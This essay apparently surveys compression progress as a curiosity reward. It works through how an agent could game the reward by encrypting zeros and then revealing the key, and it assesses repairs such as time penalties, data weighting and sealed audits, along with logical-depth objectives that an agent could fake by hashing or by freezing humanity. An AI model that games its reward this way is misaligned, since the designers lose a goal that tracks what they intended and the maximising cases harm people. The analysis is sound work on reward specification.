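In January 2010, destinyland's *Can Curiosity Be Programmed?* quoted Schmidhuber's ambition "to build an optimal scientist, then retire". Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, took Schmidhuber's claims to imply that an artificial general intelligence with a drive for compression progress might reproduce human curiosity, art and humour. Looks doubted that the match would be so close, because some things the formula counts as interesting don't interest people (a point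 Looks credits to Rayhawk), and because people discount future rewards irrationally, which affects what they prefer.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

An agent knows how much progress an object yields only after learning from it, so it needs an estimate beforehand to choose what to study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress on an object can provide that estimate. They are concerned with systems that generate their own training data and tasks, whose abilities can collapse if they train on their output indiscriminately.

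Their main tool is a version of Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit. Let K^r(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. Plotting K^r(x) against r gives the complexity-against-runtime profile of x. The curve starts near the length of x, because a fast program can simply contain x and print it. As r grows, slower but shorter programs qualify, and the curve falls in a series of drops until it reaches K(x). Each drop is a breakthrough. (If large drops still occur at very long running times, x is logically deep.)

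Herrmann and Schmidhuber judge an object in context by attaching it to the agent's compressed history and taking the profile of the two together. The object may add only noise, or it may contain a pattern of its own. They are most interested in the case where the object and the history help explain each other, such as when a new observation reveals a law that also shortens the record of earlier observations.

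They relate the profile to neural network training by counting training steps as running time and adding the network's complexity to the number of bits needed to describe its errors. This total falls when the network finds a rule that covers many examples, but not when it memorises an example, which only moves bits from the errors into the network.

However, the profile counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. The profile of the generator output from the first section therefore has an early drop that an agent without the seed cannot find in practice. Pseudorandom data like this violate Herrmann and Schmidhuber's assumption that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the best possible curve.

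### The theorem on stagnation

The proofs divide the shortest known description of an object into structure and random detail. Let k be the length of this description in bits, m the number of those bits that describe structure, and t the amount of structure the agent has searched up to. The last breakthrough came at m, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m, the distance the agent has searched since then without success, the stagnation length.

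They first assume that objects come from the Length prior, which gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The probability of another drop is then

P(another drop) = 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

where n is the length of the object and O(log n) stands for an error of at most some constant times log n. The expected further progress has the same form, so each additional bit of stagnation roughly halves it.

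The result comes from counting strings. An object with k bits of description and m bits of structure has k − m random bits, which can take any values, so there are about 2^(k−m) such objects. An object with another drop still to come has at least t bits of structure and therefore at most k − t random bits, so there are about 2^(k−t) of these. The ratio of the second count to the first is 2^(−(t−m)). The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter. Many practical systems, however, choose what to study by how much progress they have made recently.

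The theorem's formula is informative only when the stagnation length is well above the error term, which is log₂ n multiplied by an unknown constant. For an object of a billion bits, log₂ n is about 30.

The stagnation length counts bits of structure, so the decline is exponential in bits rather than in time. To convert bits into running time, the paper uses the Busy Beaver function BB(i), the longest that any program of i bits can run before halting. Ten bits of stagnation take the agent from BB(m) steps to BB(m + 10), and BB grows faster than any computable function. The theorem therefore implies an extremely slow decline when measured in ordinary computing steps. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of these running times are physically impossible, and they use experiments to gather evidence about realistic ones.

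### How much the prior matters

The same exponential appears under the Algorithmic prior, which is the paper's name for the Solomonoff prior. But the expected progress is larger than under the Length prior by a factor of about

¼ · (k − t − 1) · (k − t)

Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the agent has searched up to t = 200. Under the Length prior, if another drop occurs, it saves about 2 bits on average, because strings with many random bits vastly outnumber the others. The Algorithmic prior favours simple strings by just enough to cancel this, so all final complexities between 200 and 1,000 are about equally likely and the average saving is 400 bits. Another drop is also about 799 times as probable as under the Length prior, so the expected saving is about 160,000 times as large.

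This factor multiplies a very small number. If the last breakthrough came at m = 100, the expected progress under the Algorithmic prior is still below 10^−24 bits, ignoring the error terms. Those terms are a problem for the comparison because an error of O(log n) in the exponent can change the result by any fixed power of n, while the claimed advantage is at most about n²/4. The proof uses the same correction factor for both priors and cancels it. If the counting errors vary with the complexity of the strings, they need not cancel, and they could be as large as the advantage.

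The paper also considers the Speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that run longer. Under this prior, the chance of another breakthrough is practically zero because the next one would take a Busy Beaver amount of time. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), a January version of the paper, puts more emphasis on how strongly the link between past and future progress depends on where the objects come from.

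Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that none of these priors describes the richest subjects. In biology or the weather, each explanation seems to raise more puzzles, and they would expect a long record of discoveries to matter there. They mention the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life as artificial examples. Defining a prior that favours such objects is still an open problem.

### Tests on three small computers

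Herrmann and Schmidhuber experimented with three very simple systems that are universal in principle. A 2-Tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and appends a string determined by the first of them. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each on or off, based on the state of each cell and its two neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, but they left out the one that reads input.

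| System | Programs run | Longest program |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | About 120 million | Rules totalling 13 symbols |
| Rule 110, on a ring of 512 cells | About 34 million | 25 bits |
| Brainfuck | About 2.3 billion | 11 instructions |

They ran every program up to these lengths for at most 100,000 steps. When several programs with different running times produced the same output, they could draw that output's profile and see how much progress remained at each point. They then weighted the outputs by each prior.

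In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the number of steps since the last breakthrough grew, and it was highest under the Algorithmic prior. The Speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. These results support the general trend when time is measured in ordinary computing steps, which the theorem could not show. But the programs are tiny (11 Brainfuck instructions hold about 31 bits), so running all of them reveals the best one for every time limit. An agent studying a large object has to search for such programs and will miss most of them.

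The paper does not address data that an agent manufactures to yield progress. Its theorems treat objects as random samples from a prior, and under the priors it studies, objects with a breakthrough after a long stagnation are rare. That rarity offers little protection if the agent can build such an object itself, and the paper cites a result that for every valid profile shape, there is a string whose profile closely follows it. The January version recommends engineering synthetic environments with structure at every scale to keep a system learning. A device that released one new regularity after another would also keep the stagnation length short, so an agent that chose what to study by how recently it had produced a breakthrough would keep returning to the device.

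## Manufactured progress from hidden seeds and revealed keys

Scientific research slowly produces data that look random at first and later turn out to have a short description. An agent can get such data as fast as it can record them by building a machine that encrypts something simple and then displays the key.

### A gigabyte of encrypted zeros

The machine first draws 256 random bits from a physical noise source and hides them as a key. It then encrypts one gigabyte of zeros (eight billion bits) with a stream cipher and shows the agent the result. The cipher runs a pseudorandom generator from the key and flips each bit of the message wherever the generator's bit is 1, so encrypting zeros produces the generator's output itself. The agent's compressor can't compress this output any better than coin flips and stores it at full length.

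Next the machine displays the key. The old compressor needs 8,000,000,256 bits to encode the history, which is the history's full length. The agent's learning algorithm decrypts the stored stream with the key and gets zeros, so the new compressor can replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt eight billion zeros with this key. This instruction takes 256 bits for the key, about 40 for the number of zeros and perhaps 10,000 for the cipher's code. The reward is the difference, about 7,999,990,000 bits.

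The machine has to show the key after the stream. The table assumes that the compressor already contains the cipher's code.

| When the machine shows the key | Cost on arrival, in bits | Cost at the end, in bits | Total progress, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | About 300 | About 300 | About 0 |
| After the stream | About 8 billion | About 300 | About 8 billion |
| Never | About 8 billion | About 8 billion | 0 |

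The three histories have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, so a utility function based on that alone would hardly distinguish them. But compression progress depends on what the agent's compressor can do at each moment. The machine should therefore draw the key. If the agent picked it, the key would already be in the agent's history, and a good compressor would use it as soon as the stream began.

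The agent can repeat the procedure with a fresh key. Knowing the cipher and all the earlier keys doesn't help it predict the next stream, so the next gigabyte again takes eight billion bits to encode on arrival and about 256 once the key is revealed. After 1,000 rounds the agent has earned almost eight trillion bits of reward, and its record of the whole terabyte fits in about 33 kilobytes. Schmidhuber expects the reward from any part of the environment to fall as the agent gets better at compressing it, and writes that a good learning algorithm must predict this decline, but with fresh keys the reward does not decline.

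Honest compression yields much less reward. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* offers a nominal €500,000 for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia text. According to CoRecursive, a programming podcast, gzip shrinks the file to 322.8 megabytes and the prize requires 110.8. An agent that started with gzip and reached the target would gain about 1.7 billion bits, roughly a fifth of what it gets from one revealed key. If it encrypted the Wikipedia file and then revealed the key, it would gain about 7.1 billion bits with a prize-winning compressor. That is less than it would gain by encrypting zeros, because the decrypted text still takes 110.8 megabytes to store.

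Total progress can't exceed the compressed size of the observations when they arrive. If the compressor can always fall back on storing new data as they are, that size can't be much more than the number of bits observed. A gigabyte of encrypted zeros yields progress equal to all but about 256 of its bits, so no other input of the same length could yield noticeably more. To raise its score further, the agent has to observe more bits per second. Schmidhuber's figures for a human lifetime, 3 billion seconds at 100,000 bits per second, come to 300 trillion bits of sensory input. A machine that emits a gigabyte per second produces as much in about ten and a half hours.

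### Rayhawk's and Yudkowsky's versions

The earliest printed account is by Looks, who credits the idea to a 2009 personal communication from Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's thought experiment, a pseudorandom generator expands a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2^n bits. The agent doesn't know the seed but can look it up. Before doing so, a computationally limited agent needs about 2^n bits to store the sequence. Afterward, it needs only about n bits plus the generator's code. Increasing n makes this compression progress as large as one likes. Looks remarks that most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

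The sequence in this version is so long that the seed becomes easy to find. With n = 33, the sequence has about 8.6 billion bits, slightly more than a gigabyte, and there are equally many possible seeds. A computer that tests a million seeds per second would try them all in about two and a half hours. Testing every seed takes only about n times as many steps as reading the sequence. An agent limited to polynomial time in n, as the definition of a pseudorandom generator assumes, can't even read all 2^n bits. The 256-bit key avoids this problem because an agent can easily read a gigabyte but can't feasibly try 2^256 keys.

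Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says he raised a similar objection in the question session after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He retold the exchange in a May 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In his version, the agent builds an object that generates a secret key, encrypts a highly regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key. The blogger for The New Atlantis described Schmidhuber's talk but not the questions, and Looks doesn't mention the exchange, so the evidence for it is Yudkowsky's own account.

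Yudkowsky used the story to show how hard it is to imagine the maximum of a function. Schmidhuber had asked which good activities increase compression and answered with science and art, while Yudkowsky asked what increases it most.

Schmidhuber's more recent work still has this problem. A revealed key is exactly the case that Herrmann and Schmidhuber find most interesting, in which a new object makes shorter descriptions of stored data possible. The key alone is 256 random bits, and the stored stream also looks random, but together they compress to almost nothing.

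### A key weak enough to find

The machine could also make the agent search for the key, which would address the objection that reading a key off a screen isn't discovery. It could choose only the first 40 bits of the key at random and set the other 216 to zero. The agent would then have to search about 1.1 trillion keys, which takes at most about 18 minutes at a billion keys per second. If the stream is a terabyte long, finding the key earns eight trillion bits. Each additional random bit doubles the work, so the designer can make the puzzle as hard as the agent can manage.

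This looks more like Schmidhuber's description of discovery. The data had a regularity that the agent didn't know, and the agent found it through its own effort. The result is still useful only for that one stream.

The weak-key variant would earn the agent almost no reward for finding a key if its compressor learned to encode each new stream as a short sample of its bits plus the instruction "search for the key that produces this", because the stream would already be compressed before the key was found. The reward therefore depends on whether the search belongs to the learning algorithm, which produces new compressors, or to the compressor itself, and a designer might choose between them for convenience. With a 256-bit key the choice doesn't matter, because neither part can complete the search.

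### Free computing time

Looks argues that the exploit depends on how the agent weighs program length against running time, and on which programs it can find. The exploit fails if the agent counts only program length and its compressor has unlimited running time.

In that case the compressor can store a short sample from the start of the stream, try every possible key against it, and use the key that fits to generate the rest. For a 256-bit key, a 300-bit sample is enough, since the chance that any wrong key also fits is about 1 in 2^44. The compressor therefore needs about 300 bits plus code before the machine reveals the key, and 256 bits plus code afterwards, so the reward is a few dozen bits at most, rather than eight billion.

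The search takes an enormous amount of time, but this version of the measure doesn't count time. Looks allows any "primitive recursive" program, which is roughly one that limits each loop's repetitions before the loop starts. A program that tries 2^256 keys is allowed because that limit is known in advance.

This repair requires an agent that nobody could build, because the search would take more than 10^51 years even at a billion billion keys per second. Schmidhuber's theory also isn't about such agents, since he expects the compressor to have computational limits, and his discussion of the best learning algorithm assumes that it is "not super-complex such as Kolmogorov's". Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, note that Rayhawk's example depends on computation being limited, and prove that compression progress fails in a different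 way even when computation is unlimited.

### Charging for running time

The next repair is Schmidhuber's own alternative cost, program length plus the logarithm of running time. Schmidhuber introduced the Speed prior in 2002, and Looks links this cost to it. The prior roughly divides a program's usual weight, 2^−length, by its running time. Programs with more weight have a lower cost.

Under this measure, the compressor can still use the search program, but the steps spent searching count toward the total. The table shows Looks's calculation redone for Rayhawk's sequence and for the gigabyte. It leaves out the program code, which is roughly the same with and without the key, and assumes that testing a key takes as many steps as the key has bits.

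| Cost in bits | n-bit seed, 2^n-bit sequence | 256-bit key, one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to test keys against | n | 256 |
| Logarithm of search time | n + log₂ n | 264 |
| **Total without the key** | 2n + log₂ n | 520 |
| Key | n | 256 |
| Logarithm of time to generate the stream | n | 33 |
| **Total with the key** | 2n | 289 |
| **Reward for learning the key** | log₂ n | 231 |

In the first column, the search takes about n·2^n steps, whose logarithm is n + log₂ n. Writing out the sequence takes 2^n steps even with the seed, so the time still adds n bits. Looks gives the totals as about n + log n and about n, apparently counting only one of the two n-bit items in each, but the difference is still about log₂ n. For n = 33 the reward is about 5 bits, and it would be even smaller if the program rejected each wrong seed at the first mismatched bit.

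The logarithmic reward is a consequence of the extreme length of Rayhawk's sequence. For a key of s bits and a stream of L bits, where the search takes longer than generating the stream, the reward is about

s + log₂ s − log₂ L

so it grows with the length of the key. For the gigabyte it is 231 bits, which is tiny compared with eight billion, but the formula also shows how the agent can adapt. A longer stream now *reduces* the reward slightly, so the agent should use short ones. With a 256-bit key and a stream of only 1,000 bits, the reward is about 254 bits for 1,256 bits of observation, including the key. Without the charge for time, a long stream earns nearly one bit of reward per bit observed. With it, the agent can still earn about a fifth of a bit.

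The penalty for running time also does not stop the agent from repeating the exploit. If 1,000 short streams arrive first and the machine then reveals all their keys together, the agent earns only about 254 bits in total, because doing 1,000 searches instead of one adds just 10 bits to the logarithm of the running time. But if the machine reveals each key before starting the next stream, every new stream restores the full penalty for a search and every key removes it, so the agent earns about 245,000 bits over 1,000 rounds.

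All this assumes that the old compressor can use the search program. A compressor with realistic limits can't complete 2^264 steps, so it stores the gigabyte uncompressed. The table compares the repairs for the gigabyte, again not counting the program code.

| Cost and ability | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, unlimited search | About 256 | 256 | About 0 |
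| Length and log time, unlimited search | 520 | 289 | 231 |
| Length and log time, no search | About 8 billion | 289 | About 8 billion |

In the last row, the charge for time makes no difference. It is about 33 bits for both copying the stored stream and generating it, because they take about the same number of steps. Looks concludes that the "pathological behavior" disappears when the measure ignores time, but that compression progress is meant for agents too limited to search through the seeds.

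A designer could penalize time much more heavily, for example by a fixed number of bits per step. If decryption took ten steps per bit and copying took one, a penalty above one-ninth of a bit per step would make decryption score worse than copying. But it would have the same effect on any other explanation that needs ten steps to predict a bit. Calculating a planet's position from the law of gravity takes many more steps than copying the position from a table, so an agent with this penalty would prefer the table.

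### Weighting the data

Since charging for time doesn't help a limited agent, Looks proposes "weighted compression progress". The designer decides in advance how much each kind of data matters. Compressing a pseudorandom sequence earns nothing, while compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces earns something. Looks gives no formula, but a simple version would divide the history into parts and multiply the bits saved on each part by a weight:

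reward = Σ w(i) · (old cost of part i − new cost of part i), summed over the parts i

If the encrypted gigabyte has a weight of zero, revealing its key earns nothing. The weight has to be zero or extremely small, because even at one in a million, each revealed key earns 8,000 units, and the agent can use as many keys as it likes.

Looks also proposes that the weights explain human curiosity. People care about faces and personal relationships before they learn to compress anything about them, and Looks thinks that even music and mathematics matter to people because both grow out of bodily experience. This would explain why people find Rayhawk's sequence dull, although the weight is set using the fact that they do.

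Someone has to choose an artificial agent's weights for books, faces and every other kind of data, but a goal based on information was supposed to replace such lists of values. The weights also have to cover data that nobody has seen yet. If unfamiliar data get a weight of zero, the agent has no reason to investigate a new phenomenon, which was the purpose of making it curious. But a positive weight may also reward the agent for the output of a new encryption machine, because that output may count as unfamiliar.

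Weights based on the type of data are also easy to get around. A program could write stories in which the generator picks one of two synonyms at 50,000 places. The text would be readable, and revealing the key would save up to 50,000 bits. It could also draw realistic faces and use the generator to place every freckle. To exclude these cases, the weights would have to distinguish the bits that carry a story's meaning from those that select a synonym. That requires a theory of which information matters, and Looks doesn't supply one.

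Looks's other proposal concerns the timing of rewards. In standard theory, a reward r delayed by t is worth r·γ^t now, with γ between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value it at something closer to r/(1 + t), which makes their preferences inconsistent. Offered 50 units now or 100 in two days, they take the 50, because 100/3 is only about 33. If both rewards are ten days further away, they prefer the 100. Looks infers that people enjoy experiences that release compression progress gradually, such as studying a complicated painting, because they would otherwise take the quick rewards first and spoil the rest. A revealed key releases all its progress at once, which may be another reason why people don't enjoy it. This wouldn't deter an artificial agent that discounts consistently.

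### Progress on data the agent cannot choose

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose measuring progress on a fixed set of test data instead of the agent's own history. "Goodhart-resistant" refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. The test data are "sealed", meaning that the agent can't select, alter or inspect them, apart from receiving its scores. If E(p) is the average cost of encoding the test data with model p, the reward is

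reward = E(old model) − E(new model)

When the rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving E(first model) − E(last model). The agent's total reward therefore can't exceed its model's real improvement on the test data. With the same cancellation, the earlier agent could lower its final term by going back to a blank wall, where observations are simple. Here the test data are fixed, so the agent can lower E(last model) only by improving its model.

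A revealed key then adds no utility, because knowing it doesn't help to encode the test data. Even if the test data included streams from similar machines, those streams would have different keys. The test detects the exploit's flaw, that the agent has explained one stream without learning anything that applies to another.

The reward also has to be signed, so that the agent loses reward when its model gets worse. If the designer replaced negative rewards with zero, the agent could repeatedly forget something and earn a reward for relearning it. Under ordinary compression progress, the same mistake would let an agent repeatedly delete and reread a key, earning eight billion bits each time from the same gigabyte.

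Mittal and Gupta tested their proposal on models that learned to transform coloured grids, using 24 kinds of learnable puzzle and 8 kinds of pure noise. Progress measured on the data that the model had chosen for itself was about 40 times the progress on the sealed test. Choosing training data by sealed-test progress gave a final accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 33.8% for a reward based on prediction error. But sampling all the sources equally gave 37.6%, so the practical benefit was small. The experiment used noise that no key could explain, so it supports the general principle but does not directly test the encryption exploit.

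In practice the test set is finite, and a powerful model might memorise it. For all the models the agent could reach, let Δ be the largest difference between the loss on the test set and the loss on the population it was drawn from. Mittal and Gupta prove that measured progress can exceed true progress by at most 2Δ, however long the agent runs. For a large neural network, Δ may be too big for this guarantee to be useful. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 items, its measured loss fell by 2.39 while its true loss rose by 1.50.

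The sealed test has a drawback similar to that of Looks's weights, since someone must choose the data. Learning about anything outside the test earns no reward unless it helps with the test. The total reward is also finite, so once the agent has learned whatever the test can measure, it has no further reason to explore. Schmidhuber wanted an agent that keeps looking for new regularities throughout its life.

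### Embedded agency and literal maximisation

Some online commenters thought Yudkowsky's example reveals a problem with embedded agency rather than with the value of compression. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so it can interfere with its own reward or memory. Others compared the exploit to wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

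The exploit works even in the standard model, where the agent is separate from its environment and can't modify itself. The machine the agent builds is an ordinary object in that environment. The compressor, the history and the reward calculation all work as Schmidhuber specified, and the agent does end up with a much shorter description of what it saw. An agent that found an encrypted disk in one drawer and then the key in another would earn the same reward without having built anything. Solving the problems of embedded agency would therefore not remove the exploit.

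The agent may seem to be cheating because it creates the puzzle it is about to solve. A designer could refuse to reward progress on data that the agent helped to produce, but that would rule out scientific experiments, such as those at a particle collider, along with the encryption machine. The agent could also get around the rule by looking for files that other people have encrypted.

Another reply is that compression progress is valuable even though maximising it literally would be bad. More gold is usually good for a person, but turning the whole universe into gold would be terrible, and on this view nearly every simple goal has the same problem. This is a fair defence of Schmidhuber's account of human curiosity, because people have many other desires and limited opportunities to pursue any of them. But anyone who uses it to defend the formula as an agent's goal has conceded Yudkowsky's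 point.

It also overstates how much maximisation the exploit requires. Encrypted files and their keys are common, so a simple learning agent might come across a pair by accident, without searching every possible policy for the best one. If the agent repeats whatever has earned the most reward so far, one experience worth eight billion bits would be enough to make it look for more pairs.

The designer could limit the drive, for example by capping the curiosity reward at 1,000 bits per day and adding it to a reward for outside tasks. The agent would then have little reason to fill buildings with encryption machines. But it could collect the day's full curiosity reward in a fraction of a second from one short stream and its key. It would then have no incentive to investigate anything else until the next day, unless an outside task required it.

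## Rewarding depth and structure instead of length

The exploits so far all use objects that are quick to make. A computer can write a gigabyte of zeros, coin flips or encrypted zeros in seconds, but a living cell or a library has a long history. A designer could therefore reward evidence of a long history instead of counting bits.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of this kind, logical depth, in 1988. Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that if the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

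Looking only at the shortest program would make the measure unstable. Suppose the shortest program for some object has 1,000 bits and takes 10^15 steps, while a program of 1,005 bits takes only 10^9. A small change to the universal computer could make the faster program the shorter one, and the depth would fall by a factor of a million. Bennett therefore adds a tolerance, s:

An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

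A program is compressible by s bits if another program, at least s bits shorter, prints it. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) define depth the other way round, as the minimum time in which a sufficiently incompressible program computes the object. With a tolerance of 20 bits, the object in the example has a depth of at most about 10^9 steps, because the faster program is only about five bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett regards such extra bits as ad hoc assumptions, so high significance means that every faster explanation of the object needs many of them.

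An object can have high depth and low Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett imagines a copy of Earth's history in which a pseudorandom generator determines the outcome of every chance event. A short program could reproduce the resulting plants and animals, so their complexity would be very low, but they would be about as deep as the real ones.

### Sophistication

Another way to separate structure from noise is to split an object's description into two parts. The first part is a model, a program that gives every possible string a probability P(x). The other part picks out the actual string, which takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits. Sophistication is the length of the shortest model for which

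length(P) + log₂(1/P(x)) ≤ K(x) + s

where s is again a tolerance. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, attributes the measure to Koppel.

The table gives scores for four strings, each one billion bits long. The scores assume that writing a bit takes one step and that the pseudorandom generator needs ten steps per bit. The simulation applies simple rules for 10^18 steps and saves snapshots along the way. Its program has 10,000 bits, and no shortcut exists.

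| String of one billion bits | Logical depth, in steps | Sophistication, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 1 billion | At most about 40, plus a constant |
| Fair coin flips | About 1 billion | At most about 40, plus a constant |
| Generator output | About 10 billion | At most about 10,000 |
| Snapshots from the simulation | About 10^18 | At most about 10,000 |

Coin flips are shallow because a program that prints them verbatim is close to the shortest one that produces them. They are also unsophisticated, because a model that gives every string of that length the same probability can be specified by the length alone. Random bits padded with zeros, which defeated the attempt to reward intermediate complexity, score about as low as coin flips on both measures.

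The simulation is deep but not sophisticated, since the shortest program for an object can always serve as its model. The same is true of processes that involve chance. Suppose a short program simulates a planet's physics for a stated number of steps, with coin flips deciding every chance event. That program is a model of its outputs, and nearly all of them are typical of it, since the probability of an output x whose complexity is more than c bits below log₂(1/P(x)) is at most 2^−c, where P(x) is the probability that the program produces x.

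If simple physical laws and chance produced the world's libraries, those laws are an adequate model of the books and the text counts as random detail, provided the tolerance is about as large as the model. An agent in such a world is very unlikely to make anything with a sophistication much higher than the combined length of the laws and its own program. Sophistication is therefore hard to fake, but an agent with a utility function based on it would have little to do.

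### The slow growth law

Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

This is because a fast process adds only a little time to a fast explanation. Suppose an incompressible program outputs a shallow object in a million steps, and a 100-bit program converts this object into a new one in another million. Running the two programs in sequence produces the new object in about two million steps. The combined program can't be compressed by much more than 100 bits, since the rest of it is incompressible. So at any significance well above 100 bits, the new object's depth is at most about two million steps.

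Coin flips could produce part of a deep object by luck. But they are almost never compressible by 100 bits, so raising the significance level by 100 bits practically rules this out.

This makes depth very hard to fake with little computation. An agent that can run only a billion steps can't make an object with the depth of a 10^18-step computation, unless it starts from something deep or is extraordinarily lucky. Enlarging the object by copying it or padding it with zeros or random digits barely changes its depth.

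The law doesn't prevent an agent from moving deep objects around. In Bennett's example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient solution immediately makes the contents much deeper, but the growth of billions more adds little. An agent can raise its score by downloading a deep file if its utility function scores only its own disk, but not if the function scores the whole world.

Revealing an encryption key could still produce one sudden reward. Suppose a machine encrypts a deep string by flipping its bits according to a pad, an equally long string of coin flips. The encrypted string and the pad are each shallow, but together they are deep. If an agent has already recorded the encrypted string, the depth of its history jumps when the machine reveals the pad. Encrypting the same deep string with a new pad earns nothing more, because the history already contains that string. Someone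 has to compute another deep string for each further reward.

### Buying depth with hardware

An agent with enough hardware can simply do the computing. It could use a hash function, a short program that scrambles any input into, say, 256 bits that look random. The agent feeds each result back into the function and saves every trillionth one until it has a million. This takes 10^18 hashes and produces a record of 256 million bits.

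The record is extremely deep if the hash function has no shortcut. A program can skip a trillion hashes only by containing the next saved result, which takes 256 bits. To halve the running time, it would have to contain half a million results, or about 128 million unnecessary bits.

The agent can also divide the work among many processors. Ten thousand chips, each computing its own chain at ten million hashes per second, would perform 10^18 hashes in about four months. They would produce about as much depth as a single chain of 10^18 hashes, because a universal computer that executes one step at a time would have to compute every hash. Since this goal rewards computing time, which Looks's repair penalized, the agent would now fill warehouses with processors instead of disks.

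The agent has to finish the computation and keep the results. Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it makes a computer run for a very long time before halting. Such an input may still be shallow, because it contains no evidence that anyone has run it.

Bennett also argues that, if cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, a process can create deep objects with very little memory, in time polynomial in their depth. Anyone with enough computing time can therefore create deep objects under the same kind of assumption that makes hidden keys useful for exploiting compression progress.

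Measuring depth is harder than producing it. Brown and Ventura point out in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity* that a short, slow program doesn't prove its output is deep, because another short program might produce the same output quickly. In principle, one can prove an object is deep by running every fast program and finding a shorter replacement for each one that outputs the object, but the effort grows exponentially. Nobody can prove that a particular object is shallow, because that would require proving that some fast program is incompressible.

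A working agent would therefore need to estimate depth. If the designer used the running time of the shortest *known* program as the estimate, the agent could make a string of zeros seem deep by writing a program that counts to a trillion before printing them, and hiding the shorter program that only prints them.

Even a perfect measurement would not make the hashes useful. *Measuring Complexity* argues that logical depth measures the computation needed to produce something, and compares treating that computation as value to Marx's labour theory of value. A simpler tool is usually better than a more complex one that does the same job.

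### Depth relative to humanity

One response is to reward only the depth that comes from human history. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes this goal for a "supercontroller", a machine that is arbitrarily good at achieving its objective:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Here u is a description of the universe, and h is a description of humanity at the time the machine starts, including human DNA, brains, culture and technology. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that receives h as input.

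The subtraction is meant to stop the machine from replacing people with computers. Suppose two futures each have a depth of 100 units. In one, human life has continued, and a computer that starts from h needs only 40 units to compute that future, so g is 60. In the other, the machine has erased humanity and covered the galaxy with grey goo. Knowing h doesn't help to compute the goo, so D(u/h) is also 100 and g is zero. Using a full description of humanity is also meant to spare the designer from listing human values, which must be somewhere in h.

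The author first proposed maximising the ratio D(u/h)/D(u), which *rewards* depth relative to humanity, but changed the formula after readers objected. In the new post, the author called the use of h "a hack, perhaps" and claimed only that g would keep humanity in existence, not that the resulting future would be good. The author also worried that the fastest route from h to u might depend on something inessential about humanity, and suggested averaging the running times of many programs instead of taking the minimum.

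One commenter thought that the machine would hash h repeatedly and fill the universe with the results, because the results are easier to compute with h than without it. Another agreed that the computation didn't have to use anything interesting about people. The author wasn't convinced, and asked whether the hashed value would be algorithmically random.

A rough bound on g helps to settle this. A computer can always produce u by first computing h and then computing u from h, so D(u) is at most D(h) + D(u/h), ignoring error terms. This means g can't exceed D(h), the depth that humanity already had when the machine started. Further hashing adds as much to D(u/h) as to D(u), so it doesn't increase g. But the commenters were right that the formula doesn't require living people, since the machine can get the full score by keeping a copy of h in a vault.

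Another commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* came close to this by suggesting that the machine could put people in stasis pods and superheat the moon. The author replied that heat adds entropy but not depth, and that the machine would do better to freeze humanity and create "fractal grey goo". The author estimated D(u/h) in that case as roughly D(u) − D(h), which makes g about D(h), the same as the machine would get from the frozen humans alone. It would therefore have no reason to make the goo or wake anyone up.

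Several commenters thought that the proposal depended entirely on h. If programmers can describe humanity well enough to compute g, they could tell the machine directly not to let humanity cease to exist. The author answered that describing everything that might matter is easier than identifying what is essential. This is a reason to use h, but it doesn't explain why the goal should involve depth.

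### Organised complexity as an intrinsic value

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that depth, which they call organised complexity, is valuable in itself. They propose three imperatives: to preserve it, to increase it, and to promote whatever preserves and increases it. They say that using its growth as a utility function may be possible and desirable.

They mainly argue that depth accounts for many things people already value. Killing a person, losing a species and burning the last copy of a book all destroy something that took a long time to produce and would be hard to rebuild. Because the definition is mathematical, it also applies to robots and extraterrestrials, unlike human happiness. The third imperative covers objects with little depth of their own, such as a library's security system.

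They admit that nobody can compute depth exactly, but note that the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which researchers still approximate. They also recognise that applying depth strictly might value a genius above an average person. They avoid this conclusion by appealing to equal rights and social efficiency, which don't follow from the depth of the individuals.

It is harder to decide how to combine the depth of many objects. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals without choosing one. The first is to maximise the depth of everything taken together, so two identical books count for little more than one, as the slow growth law would suggest. But Bennett notes that a small fragment can contain evidence of the entire depth of a much larger system, and that even one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. An agent with this goal might therefore keep a few samples and destroy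 much of the living world while barely lowering its score.

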